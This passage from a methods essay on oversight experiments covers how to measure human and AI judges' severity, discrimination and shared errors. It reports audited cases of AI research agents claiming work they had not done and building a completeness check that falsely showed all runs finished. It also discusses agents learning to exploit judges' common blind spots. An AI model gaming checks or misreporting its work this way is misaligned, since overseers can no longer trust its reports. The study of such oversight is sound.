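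They also point out that the most lenient model changed the most, and take this as a sign that the models weren't just splitting the difference. But splitting the difference would produce the same pattern, because the model furthest from the average has the furthest to move. The first group's average total scores, out of 20, were as follows.

| Model | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
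| Gemini | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Claude | 13.0 | 13.9 |
| Average of the three | 14.3 | 14.3 |

Gemini and Claude each moved about two thirds of the way to the panel's average, and GPT-5 moved about half of the way. The average didn't change, so the exchange made the panel neither stricter nor more lenient overall. Some students' scores may still have become more accurate, if the models moved towards whichever had the best evidence, but these averages can't show that.

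Some of the difference in severity also remained after the exchange. Gemini was still about one point more lenient than Claude in the first group and 0.4 points more lenient in the second. Claude and GPT-5 agreed almost perfectly, and the panel would have agreed more without Gemini. Ipeirotis and Rizakos kept it anyway, arguing that a lenient model forces the strict ones to justify their deductions. They send an examination to a human when Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than a point. This rule makes sense if Gemini's leniency is predictable but a gap between the other two is not.

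An experimenter can test whether discussion improves accuracy by comparing both the grades after discussion and the average of the independent grades with the reference grades. Averaging takes no extra time, so discussion is worth the hours it takes only if its grades are closer to the reference grades. This could happen when one judge has found something checkable, such as a table that doesn't match the data file, and can show it to the others.

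Judges should record their grades before they discuss them, because grades given after discussion are not independent. Suppose that three overseers in the invented experiment discuss each report and all adopt their average. The standard error of the panel's grade is still 0.33, but a generalizability study of the grades after discussion would find no disagreement and treat each grade as free of error.

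### Teaching the scale without teaching the subject

In the second case study by McCaffrey and colleagues, judges of social studies answers needed a college degree, but not in the field they were scoring. Someone who knows American history may know little economics, so the training materials taught judges the facts that each question required. This is sensible in an examination, where the only aim is to score the students correctly.

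Training that teaches overseers the subject changes what an oversight experiment measures. Suppose experts find 80% of the serious flaws in the reports, overseers working alone find 40%, and overseers with a critique find 60%, so the critique adds 20 percentage points. If the overseers learn enough in training to find 60% alone and 70% with the critique, the same critique adds only 10 points. The overseers are then also a poorer model of people who supervise work they don't fully understand.

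Leaving overseers untrained is also a poor option, because each will set their own standard for a 3, and some of their apparent errors will be differences in how they read the rubric. It helps to separate knowledge of the scale (which grade a report deserves once its flaws are known) from the subject knowledge needed to find those flaws.

The experimenter can train overseers to choose the right grade for a given set of flaws without spending much time on finding flaws. The overseers read a one-page description of a report and a list of flaws that experts have confirmed, then say what grade the report should get. Afterward, they see the experts' grade and the reason for it. Each exercise may take ten minutes instead of two hours, so an overseer can do a dozen in an afternoon. The exercise also helps explain why an overseer's grades are too high. If an overseer gives the right grade when the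 flaws are listed but a much higher grade to similar reports without the list, the overseer is missing flaws. If the grades are too high even with the list, the overseer is lenient.

The separation is never complete, because a list of flaws teaches people what to look for. An overseer who learns that a report lost a grade for testing 20 hypotheses and mentioning only the significant one will look for the same thing in the next report. Lists of flaws that any careful reader would understand, such as a total that doesn't add up, teach them less. The experimenter can also check for leakage by planting flaws in a few reports and testing the overseers before and after training. Six overseers with ten flaws each per test would give only a rough answer. If they caught 40% of the flaws before training, they would have to catch about 58% afterward for the rise to be clearly more than chance.

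Some training in finding flaws may be legitimate, because real supervisors of AI systems will presumably learn to trace a number to its source or rerun an analysis, and a study of untrained people would underestimate them. A reasonable test is whether the training would be possible if nobody could grade the reports correctly. Instructions for checking a calculation pass this test, but expert feedback on how well an overseer judged a virology report doesn't, because supervisors of work beyond any human's expertise would have no such experts to learn from.

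Training should also be the same for every protocol. Overseers who will work with the critique have more to learn, but giving them extra practice would make the critique look more helpful than it is, because practice with feedback improves accuracy by itself. If every overseer uses both protocols, all of them can practise both before the first real grade. If everyone grades alone for the first half, practising both would expose them to critiques too early. In that case, everyone can have the same practice without critiques, and those who get critiques later can receive a page of written instructions at that point.

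Any retraining during the study should take place between two blocks of grading, and all overseers should attend. If the experimenter excludes people for failing a qualifying test, this should happen before protocols are assigned, and the results should state how many people failed. McCaffrey and colleagues mention checking such a test by letting those who fail it score anyway in a separate study. This would show whether the test predicts poor grading or just removes people who read the rubric differently.

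Training reports must not appear in the main study, because the overseers already know their grades. They should also cover different topics, because an overseer who has heard an expert critique a report on battery chemistry will do better on the next report on that topic. This is normal practice in testing. ETS allows qualifying tests to use answers to a different question when the rubric is general and needs no special knowledge. It is better still if the training reports come from a different AI agent, because an overseer who learns in training that one agent tends to invent sample sizes will check for that in the main study. The pilot answers that Zhi and colleagues used are a good source if the pilot covered different topics.

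The examples in an AI overseer's prompt serve as its training, and the same limits apply to them. A graded report on the test topic, with the expert's reasons, can give a model knowledge it would otherwise lack. Revising the prompt until the model's grades match the experts' on the test reports also amounts to training on the test set. The experimenter should use other reports to revise the prompt and finalize its wording before grading starts.

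## When AI assistance changes how strictly judges grade

A judge who reads a list of flaws before grading a report will probably give it a lower grade, whether or not the list makes the judge better at telling good reports from bad.

An early OpenAI experiment shows how hard it is to separate greater strictness from better judgment. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in short summaries and rate each summary from 1 to 7. Some also saw up to eight critiques written by an AI model. For summaries written by the same model, the critiques lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 and raised the share of summaries in which people found a flaw from 54% to 78%.

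Some of the drop was surely deserved. Other summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted, and people found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. But the model had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, and minor flaws made up the largest part of the increase. In a separate test, people compared summaries instead of listing flaws, and the model's critiques improved their accuracy only by an amount within the noise. (That test may understate the benefit, because its standard was the combined judgment of five unassisted people, who could all have missed the same flaw.)

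Saunders and colleagues collected ratings of honest and misleading summaries for the same questions, with and without critiques. If critiques lower the ratings of both kinds equally, they make people harsher, but if they lower the ratings of misleading summaries more, they help people tell the two apart. The ratings are public, so anyone could check.

### Adding the protocol to the Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model can make this check for long reports if the experimenter adds two terms to it:

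ln [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = report quality − criterion difficulty − judge severity − critique effect − judge's own critique effect − threshold k

Both new terms are zero when the judge grades alone. The critique effect is how much stricter the average judge becomes with the critique. The judge's own critique effect is how much that judge's change in strictness differs from the average change, so these individual effects add up to zero across the judges.

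Neither term measures whether the critique helps judges tell stronger reports from weaker ones, because the model assumes that a critique lowers every report's rating by the same number of logits. Testing this requires another term that applies only when a judge sees the critique of a report in which experts have confirmed a serious flaw.

| Term | Meaning of a positive value |
|---|---|
| Critique effect | The critique makes the average judge stricter on every report |
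| Judge's own critique effect | The critique makes this judge stricter by more than the average |
| Critique effect on flawed reports | The critique lowers grades for flawed reports by more than for sound ones |

Raw grades can make judges seem to discriminate better when a critique has only made them harsher. In the worked case with thresholds of −2, 0 and 2, a critique effect of 0.5 logits lowers the average grade of a report of quality 1 from 2.98 to 2.74. It lowers the average grade of a report of quality 3 less, from 3.71 to 3.57, because those grades are bunched near the top of the scale. The gap between the two reports therefore widens from 0.73 to 0.83.

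Testing organizations use interaction terms like these to check for differential rater functioning, where a judge treats some groups of examinees differently. Khamboonruang (2023), in *Detecting differential rater severity in a high-stakes EFL classroom writing assessment*, describes it as a threat to validity and fairness, and gives gender, race and proficiency as examples of how the groups can differ. Eckes studied the writing and speaking sections of a German language test and found no gender bias among the raters as a group, but their severity varied much more across criteria or tasks than across examinees.

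Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation* describes how a standard Rasch program estimates these interactions. The program first fits the model without them and holds all the estimates fixed. It then sums the differences between actual and expected grades for one combination, such as judge C with the critique, and divides by the total variance that the model predicts for those grades.

Suppose C has graded 30 reports alone and 30 with the critique, and C's total with the critique is 6 points lower than expected. C's total alone is then 6 points higher than expected, because the program set C's severity to match all 60 grades. If each grade has a variance of 0.46, as for a report of quality 1, the variances in each half add up to 13.8. C is therefore 6/13.8, or 0.43 logits, stricter than expected with the critique and 0.43 logits more lenient alone. C's own critique effect is the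 difference, about 0.9 logits, with a standard error of about 0.38.

That is more than two standard errors from zero, but with six judges there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one will look this unusual by luck. C's ordinary fit statistics may also look normal, since random variation can hide a small systematic bias, according to Winsteps. The overall spread of the judges' individual effects is more informative. If the estimated effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and a standard error of 0.38, the real differences between judges have a standard deviation of √(0.5² − 0.38²), or about a third of a logit.

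Both protocols have to be in one model, because separate models would each set the average severity to zero and hide the critique effect.

### Cronbach's four components

The Rasch terms describe how a critique changes grades, but the experimenter has to compare the grades with the reference grades to find out whether the critique makes them more accurate. In 1955 Lee Cronbach, who later developed generalizability theory, objected to using a single accuracy score in research on how well people judge others. He divided a judge's squared error into four components, which apply equally well to reports graded on several criteria.

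Take an invented case with two reports and two criteria:

| | Statistics (reference) | Prose (reference) | Statistics (overseer) | Prose (overseer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Report 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The overseer's four errors are 0, 1, 2 and 1, so the average squared error is 1.5. Cronbach's components also add up to 1.5.

| Component | What it compares | Squared error |
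|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The overall averages (3.5 and 3.0) | 0.25 |
| Differential elevation | How far each report's average is from the overall average | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | How far each criterion's average is from the overall average | 0.25 |
| Differential accuracy | Each report's particular strengths and weaknesses, after allowing for the averages | 1.00 |

This overseer is slightly generous, ranks the reports correctly, and doesn't know that the statistics in these reports are usually weaker than the prose. Most of the error comes from missing that report 2 has terrible statistics. The name "stereotype accuracy" comes from research on judging people, where someone who knows what people are like in general can describe a stranger fairly well.

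Critiques can improve each component separately. A critique that makes judges harsher on everything changes only elevation, while critiques that complain about the statistics in every report can improve stereotype accuracy without giving the overseer any information about report 2 in particular. Differential accuracy is the relevant component for testing whether overseers can find the flaws in a particular report, but it is also the hardest to measure because it includes all the random errors in individual grades.

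### Splitting the error of a single grade

With one overall grade per report, a simpler formula is enough:

mean squared error = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × (overseer's standard deviation) × (reference standard deviation) × (1 − correlation)

The three-part decomposition follows from the formula for the variance of a difference. The difference in means is Cronbach's elevation, and the other two parts together are his differential elevation.

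Suppose the overseers' grades average 3.1 and the reference grades average 2.6, both have a standard deviation of 0.8, and they correlate at 0.5. The squared difference in means is 0.25, the equal standard deviations add nothing, and the imperfect correlation adds 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.64, so the mean squared error is 0.89. The table compares this with three possible critiques.

| Condition | Overseers' mean | Correlation | Error from the means | Error from imperfect correlation | Total error |
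|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Critique that only makes judges stricter | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Critique that only improves discrimination | 3.1 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Critique that does both but makes judges too strict | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.87 |

The critique that only makes judges stricter cuts the error by 28%, almost exactly as much as the one that helps them discriminate. The last critique seems nearly useless by this measure, although it improves discrimination as much as any in the table. An error of 0.64 is also no better than giving every report a 2.6 without reading it, because the reference grades vary around their average by that amount.

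The error also falls when overseers grade more cautiously. If they spread their grades half as widely, with a standard deviation of 0.4, an average of 2.6 and the same correlation of 0.5, the error falls from 0.64 to 0.48. The last part of the formula shrinks too, so it is not a pure measure of discrimination. The experimenter should therefore report the correlation itself, along with both means and both standard deviations.

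A small experiment will usually measure the change in severity better than the change in discrimination. If one overseer grades 30 reports under each protocol, a shift in the mean from 3.1 to 2.6 is about 2.4 times its standard error, while a rise in correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 is about 1.2 times its own. A study can therefore easily find a significant fall in error but provide little evidence on whether the overseers discriminate any better.

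### Whether to correct overseers for severity

Removing severity from an overseer's score seems harmless if the grades serve only to rank reports and the same overseers grade all of them. An overseer's half-grade of generosity may only reflect how they read the word "sound" in the rubric, and a few anchor reports would show how much to subtract. If a protocol looked better only because it corrected this generosity, anchor reports could fix the same problem with less effort.

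The argument fails when an organization acts on every report with a grade of 3 or more. If we treat the grades in the example as continuous and normally distributed, with anything above 2.5 counting as 3 or more, the results for 100 reports are roughly as follows.

| | Overseers alone (mean 3.1) | After removing severity (mean 2.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that pass | 77 | 55 |
| Passed by the overseer, failed by the experts | 29 | 17 |
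| Failed by the overseer, passed by the experts | 6 | 17 |

The overseer agrees with the experts on 65 reports before the correction and 67 after it, so the correction hardly changes how often the overseer is right, but it does change which mistakes the overseer makes. An organization that fears acting on a flawed report would much rather its overseers pass 17 flawed reports than 29. It would be wrong to rely on the corrected figure if its overseers will work without the correction.

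The main question is therefore whether anyone can correct for severity in practice. Estimating an overseer's severity requires reference grades, and oversight experiments are meant to model a future in which nobody can supply them. An offset estimated on topics that experts understand may not hold for topics that they don't. This seems a strong reason to count severity against overseers whenever their grades will be used as absolute levels.

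But a critique that reduces bad passes by making all judges stricter should get only limited credit, since an organization could get a similar result by requiring a higher average grade before it acts. The strictness may also depend on arbitrary details of the critique. In an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 when they saw four critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. If grades fall as the list of critiques grows, the experimenter could get almost any average grade by changing its length.

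Experimenters should probably report the raw error, the error after removing the difference in means, and the number of bad passes. For the corrected error, they should estimate each overseer's severity on half of the reports and apply the correction to the other half, because an offset estimated and tested on the same grades always removes the difference in means.

### An AI judge 0.83 points below the panel

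*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) provides a real case in which severity and discrimination diverge. Student teams wrote 70 one-page proposals for research on AI, and a panel of human reviewers and four AI judges scored them from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Average absolute error | Average difference from the panel | Rank correlation with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | +0.23 | 0.42 |
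| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | +0.03 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | −0.83 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | +0.34 | 0.28 |
| One human reviewer | 0.57 | – | 0.58 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest average error of the four AI judges but the highest correlation with the panel's scores. Its average absolute and signed errors are nearly equal in size, so scores above the panel's can account for only about 3% of its total error. It scored almost everything lower than the panel did, and adding a constant to its scores would remove much of the error.

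Severity alone doesn't explain how the other AI judges differed from the panel. Gemini's average was nearly the same as the panel's, yet its error was large, probably because it spread its scores too widely. Qwen's error was about the same as a single human reviewer's, but its correlation was half as high, so it probably gave most proposals similar, middling scores. Chen and colleagues don't report the standard deviations, which would show whether these explanations are right.

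Sonnet's lead in correlation is small for a sample of 70 proposals, particularly as each team wrote two of them. When the judges directly ranked proposals on the same question, GPT-4.1 ordered 80.5% of pairs the same way as the panel, and Sonnet ordered 71.3% the same way. Despite its severity, Sonnet seems about as discerning as the other judges, but these results don't show that it was the most discerning.

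Chen and colleagues also found a judge-by-group effect. Half of the proposals came from teams that had worked with AI. The human panel gave both groups the same average score, 3.605, but GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher than the others. The evidence for this difference between GPT-4.1 and the panel is moderate. The difference could be chance when analyzed per proposal (p = 0.059), and it is clearly significant (p = 0.011) only when the analysis pools all six scores for each proposal. Those scores are correlated, so they provide less evidence than six independent observations would.

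If GPT-4.1 had supplied the reference grades for comparing the two groups, the experimenter would have found a benefit from AI assistance that the human panel's grades did not show. Subtracting GPT-4.1's average generosity of 0.23 would not correct this, because it graded one group more generously than the other. The same could happen when an AI reference grader scores reports from several agents, so its severity needs checking separately for each agent.

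### The DeepMind rater-assistance study

The largest experiment discussed here on how assistance changes human judgments measured only accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited on Prolific, an online platform, whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were factually accurate. The main test used the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least confident. Separate groups of about 72 people rated these sentences, either unaided or with one of nine kinds of assistance. Showing people the search results and the quotations the fact-checker had selected raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. No other kind of assistance produced a significant gain, partly because people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

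When judges mark each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, severity means how readily a judge calls a sentence inaccurate. Suppose a judge catches 70% of the inaccurate sentences and wrongly rejects 35% of the accurate ones. After reading some search results, the judge becomes more suspicious, catching 80% and wrongly rejecting 47%. Under the usual model, which treats the evidence for each kind of sentence as normally distributed, the judge is no better than before at telling the two kinds apart. But the share of correct judgments rises from 69% to 73% if three quarters of the sentences are inaccurate, and falls from 66% to 60% if three quarters are accurate.

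Jain and colleagues break accuracy down by whether the AI was right, not by whether the sentence was accurate, so their figures can't show how much of the six-point gain comes from suspicion and how much from better discrimination between accurate and inaccurate sentences. They also counted ratings of "unsupported" or "disputed" as "inaccurate", which probably raises suspicious people's scores if most of the sentences are inaccurate. Reporting the share of inaccurate sentences that people caught and the share of accurate ones that they rejected would be enough to separate suspicion from discrimination.

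Neither Saunders and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues report the decomposition, though other oversight experiments may. Chen and colleagues come closest among these studies, with a table of error, bias and correlation for AI judges, but their study compares judges, not protocols.

### Practice, order and carry-over

The DeepMind study also shows how easily researchers can mistake the effect of practice for a benefit of assistance. People rating alone were 67.3% accurate on the 280 sentences in the second round and 74.1% accurate in the third, which drew on the same pool of participants. This gain was larger than any that assistance produced. Some of it may have come from better raters being more likely to return, but an experimenter who tested everyone alone first and with assistance afterwards would have attributed all of it to the assistance.

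Jain and colleagues guarded against this by collecting new unassisted ratings in each round, but one of their main results compares ratings from different rounds. They let the AI rate the sentences it was confident about and took a majority vote of people for the rest. This combination was 89.3% accurate with unassisted people from the first round and 91.3% accurate with assisted people from a later round that was open to earlier participants. In the third round, when both groups came from the same practised pool, accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with it. They acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the difference between rounds.

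Counterbalancing deals with practice by having half of the judges start with one protocol and half with the other, so that any improvement over time affects both protocols equally. It can't remove carry-over that runs in one direction. Suppose the critique lowers grades by 0.5, and judges who start with it remain 0.2 stricter when they later grade alone. The measured effect is then 0.5 for judges who grade alone first and 0.3 for judges who start with the critique, or 0.4 on average.

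Comparing the two groups' unassisted grades would not reliably reveal a carry-over of 0.2, because with three judges per group, ordinary differences in severity give that comparison a standard deviation of 0.23. This favours the plan in which all six judges first grade alone and only three then receive critiques.

Carry-over is much stronger when the same judge grades the same report under both protocols. Saunders and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing anyone who had already read the text. If the same judge gives both grades, the unassisted grade has to come first, because the judge can't forget a critique. The judge would then read the critique and decide whether to change the grade.

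Having judges grade a report alone and then regrade it with a critique saves time on long reports, because the second grade might take half an hour instead of two hours. For 180 pairs of grades, the total would be 450 hours instead of 720. If half of the judge-by-report component of 0.24 is the judge's stable opinion, which cancels, the comparison would have a standard deviation of about 0.04 instead of 0.05. However, this design measures how a critique changes a grade the judge has already given. Judges may defend their first grade, or lower it only because they have had another half hour to think, so they should regrade some of the reports without a critique. Committing to a grade first is also a protocol in its own right. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it.

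Assistance may also help some judges and harm others, which an average would hide. In the third round of the DeepMind study, the practised raters gained nothing from search results and quotations, and those who also saw everything else, including the AI's verdicts and its confidence, did worse than those working alone (70.0% against 74.1%). If skill matters this much, a critique could help the weaker overseers in a panel and mislead the stronger ones. The experimenter should report each judge's change in mean and in correlation, and test whether the judges who were least accurate alone gained the most. To avoid mistaking regression to the mean for a gain, the experimenter should use one set of reports to identify the weak judges and another to measure their gains.

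AI overseers make most of this easier. Separate calls share no memory, so every overseer can grade every report under both protocols without carry-over or practice effects. With six AI overseers and 60 reports, that takes 720 calls, and the experimenter can calculate every part of the error separately for each overseer.

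## Errors that all judges share

Suppose report 12 in the invented experiment uses an impressive statistical method that is wrong for its data, and all six judges overrate the report by the same amount, b logits. The Rasch equation for each of their grades is then

ln [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = (report quality + b) − criterion difficulty − judge severity − threshold k

The model contains quality and the shared error b only as a sum. A report of quality 0 that all the judges overrate by 1 has the same probability of receiving each grade as a report of quality 1 that they all judge correctly, so we cannot tell the two apart, however many grades these judges give. Infit and outfit also look normal, because each judge's grades are consistent with what the model predicts from the other five judges' grades.

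The many-facet model assumes that all judges are competent, even if some pass more people than others, as *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) reviews richer models that also estimate shifts in each judge's severity and how each judge uses the scale. These added terms describe differences between judges, so an error that all judges share remains in the estimate of the work's quality.

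Like a single judge's severity, a shared bias doesn't change the ranking if it is the same for every report. The ranking can change if the judges overrate some reports, such as the most fluent ones, more than others.

Generalizability theory also cannot separate errors that all the judges share from quality. Suppose that 0.10 of the report component of 0.32 comes from shared errors and 0.22 from quality. With six judges the generalizability coefficient is still 0.89, but quality accounts for only 61% (0.22/0.36) of the variance in the reports' average scores. As the number of judges grows without limit, the coefficient approaches 1, but quality's share approaches only 69%.

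### Why the problem is smaller in schools

Education researchers can reply that trained judges who know the subject rarely share a large bias. Eckes (2020), in *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, describes a case where the size of the bias can be measured. Nine trained raters marked 200 people's short answers to 15 questions in a German listening test, and so did an expert who had helped select and train them. Eckes fixed the expert's severity at 0 and found that seven of the nine raters were significantly stricter.

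The nine raters' average severity was 0.15 logits, and they marked 54% of the answers correct where the expert marked 57%. That is a small shared difference, given that the test-takers' abilities covered a range of 8.2 logits. A model fitted to the nine raters alone would have hidden it. (The expert may also have been the lenient one, which a single expert's marks can't show.)

This reply holds when judges could do the task themselves and make mistakes for different reasons. Most of the answers in Eckes's study were a word or a short phrase, and the raters had a list of correct answers. Overseers without expert knowledge may all rely on how confident the report seems, in which case they will err in the same direction.

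The AI that wrote the report may also have learned what judges like. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes how AI judges often choose the better of two responses, and how those choices are then used to train other models. This training rewards anything that raises the grade, including whatever the judges' shared errors favor. Suppose an agent writes many reports and its developer keeps those that six judges grade one point above average. On the invented numbers, the kept reports are on average 0.61 points better, the judges' shared errors add 0.28 points, and luck adds the remaining 0.11.

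Repeated rounds of training could make the overrated part larger if seeming right is easier than being right. Students also learn to please examiners, but they get far less practice than a model does in training. How much this affects long reports is an empirical question.

### The effective number of judges

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that judges make different errors. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n judges is as accurate as the average of this many independent judges:

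effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Three judges whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5, independent judges. Adding more such judges never brings the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Calling the same AI judge repeatedly is an extreme case, because most of its error stays the same from call to call.

Hossain and colleagues measured this for AI judges that chose the better of two responses. The table gives results for the same 400 pairs, with the correct choices taken from an existing benchmark.

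| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 92% |

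The judges came from three different companies, but their errors were correlated. A panel with a high effective number of independent judges can still be inaccurate. The ten open-weight judges are equivalent to nearly four independent ones, but their majority vote is far less accurate than any single frontier judge, partly because ties count as wrong.

The correlation of 0.56 between frontier judges' errors may be too high, because some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of the pairs, the judges' apparent errors would correlate at 0.46, because judges who answered correctly would all contradict the same wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues showed that random label errors hardly matter for the open-weight judges, but those judges err on more than a third of the pairs, so a few wrong labels have little effect on their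 results.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored their answers against the majority answer of 100 people. Because the models' errors overlapped, the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

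Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, so people seem more independent than AI models. But the comparison favours people because their majority answer is treated as correct, so a mistake that most of them make isn't counted as an error.

People may judge less independently when they share an AI assistant. Suppose an overseer working alone finds 40% of serious flaws. Overseers then read a critique that lists half of the flaws. They find 90% of the listed flaws but only 30% of the others, because they search less on their own. Each overseer now finds 60% of the flaws, but most of the flaws they miss are ones the critique left out.

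| Three overseers | Each finds | At least one of the three finds |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 40% | 78% |
| Sharing one critique | 60% | 83% |
| With three critiques that miss different flaws | 60% | 94% |

The shared critique raises each overseer's detection rate by 20 percentage points but the panel's by only 5, and the three overseers then count as 1.7 independent ones. Giving each overseer a separate critique would help if the critiques missed different flaws. Three critiques from one model probably wouldn't, and the results for AI judges suggest that critiques from three companies' models may not either. An experimenter can cheaply check whether they do by testing the critiques on reports with known flaws before any overseer starts work.

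### Questions with known answers

An experimenter can detect an error that all judges share if the task has a known correct answer. Both experiments in *Confirmation bias* used two-choice questions, each with one correct answer, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In the second experiment of *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They gave a probability for each answer, a new one after seeing GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and a final one after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

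Participants' final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later wave that offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. One likely reason is that a wrong answer usually contains several true claims, and people who confirmed one of them trusted the whole answer more.

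Participants also seem to have made the same mistakes. In the group without the list, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 0.04. If each person had a 74% chance of being right on every question, chance alone would produce about 0.06. The smaller spread means that most people got the same questions right and the same ones wrong, as they would if they deferred to GPT-4.

Ten other people answered the questions with online research but no AI. Their average was also 73%, but their standard deviation was 0.12. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and no larger group did the same research without seeing an AI answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people grew more confident in wrong answers than that GPT-4's answers caused this.

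The first experiment suggests that it helps to read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking to the AI. People who had read them moved less towards the AI's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. This came from an exploratory analysis, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

*Confirmation bias* also offers a less optimistic explanation of why an AI assistant helped participants in Anthropic's 2022 experiment. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest, a strategy that works only while people know things that the model doesn't. On the academic questions, participants who had longer conversations with the assistant were less often correct, although people may simply talk longer about harder questions.

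GPT-4 is an old model, and according to the published version, the null results apply only to these simple protocols and settings. Two-choice questions also have only one wrong answer. Overseeing a long report is probably harder, because the overseer has to work out which of its hundreds of claims to doubt.

### Scoring judges against experts

When a task has no certain answer, an expert's grade can stand in for one. In the 1990s George Engelhard, an American researcher in educational measurement, adapted the many-facet model to measure judges' accuracy directly. The data are no longer the grades themselves but whether each grade matches the expert's:

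ln [P(match) / P(no match)] = ease of the report + ease of the criterion + judge's accuracy

In the accuracy model, a report's ease is high if judges tend to grade it as the expert did. If all six overseers overrate report 12, the ordinary model estimates its quality as high, while the accuracy model estimates its ease as low. If no overseer matches the expert on any criterion, the accuracy model has no finite estimate of the report's ease, and the experimenter should list the report as one that every overseer got wrong.

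Eckes applied this model to the listening test. The nine raters matched the expert on 92.8% of the marks, with individual rates from 92% to 95%. The most accurate rater was also significantly stricter than the expert, so accuracy and severity are partly separate. Test-takers' answers differed much more in how easy they were to mark accurately (a standard deviation of 0.69 logits) than raters did in accuracy (0.14). In an oversight experiment, a list of the reports that are hard to grade may therefore be more useful than a ranking of the overseers.

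Exact match is a crude measure on a four-grade scale. When the correct grade is 4, an overseer who gives a 3 scores no better than one who gives a 1, so the experimenter should also report severity and correlation.

### Planted and documented flaws

Planting a flaw in a report tests judges with more certainty than comparing them with an expert's opinion, because the experimenter knows the flaw is there. The experimenter copies a report that experts have checked and makes one serious change to the copy, such as giving the results of a different analysis from the one in the methods section. Each judge grades the flawed version of half the reports and the original version of the rest, as in the experiment with polished and clumsy prose.

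Any error caused by the topic or the prose then cancels out, and the comparison is just as precise. If experts lower their grades by 1.5 for these flaws and the overseers lower theirs by 0.2, the overseers are missing most of the flaws, even if they agree closely with one another.

Planted flaws only test for problems that someone thought to plant. They may also be easier to spot than an agent's own errors, since an edited table can contradict a sentence elsewhere that the experimenter forgot to change. An agent whose training rewarded approval may make mistakes that judges are especially likely to miss, and experimenters can't plant those mistakes without knowing what they are.

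Flaws that auditors have documented in real AI-written work avoid the second problem. The AI judge in *Into the Unknown* failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity. It found that 90 of these didn't match their code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to run four types of experiment at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completeness check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported that all 41 runs were complete.

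An auditor can find this flaw without knowing the science by comparing the plan with the schedule, but an overseer who reads only the paper may be unable to find it. Documented flaws therefore also show which files overseers need.

Auditors can miss flaws too, and the overlap between two audits gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose two experts audit the same reports separately. One finds 12 serious flaws, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second expert found half of the first expert's flaws, so if they search independently, the second expert found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Between them they found 16, so about four remain. If both tend to overlook the same kind of flaw, more than four remain.

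### When experts and graders disagree

*Into the Unknown* also compared its automated grader with the scientists who read three follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists compared each follow-up with the original in quality and impact, and said whether it met the research goal and what its major weaknesses were. The experimenters split the answers into individual criticisms, then checked whether the grader's rubric covered each one and, if so, whether the grader's verdict agreed with the scientist's.

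| | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Agreement on covered criticisms | Covered and agreed, share of all criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the goal | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
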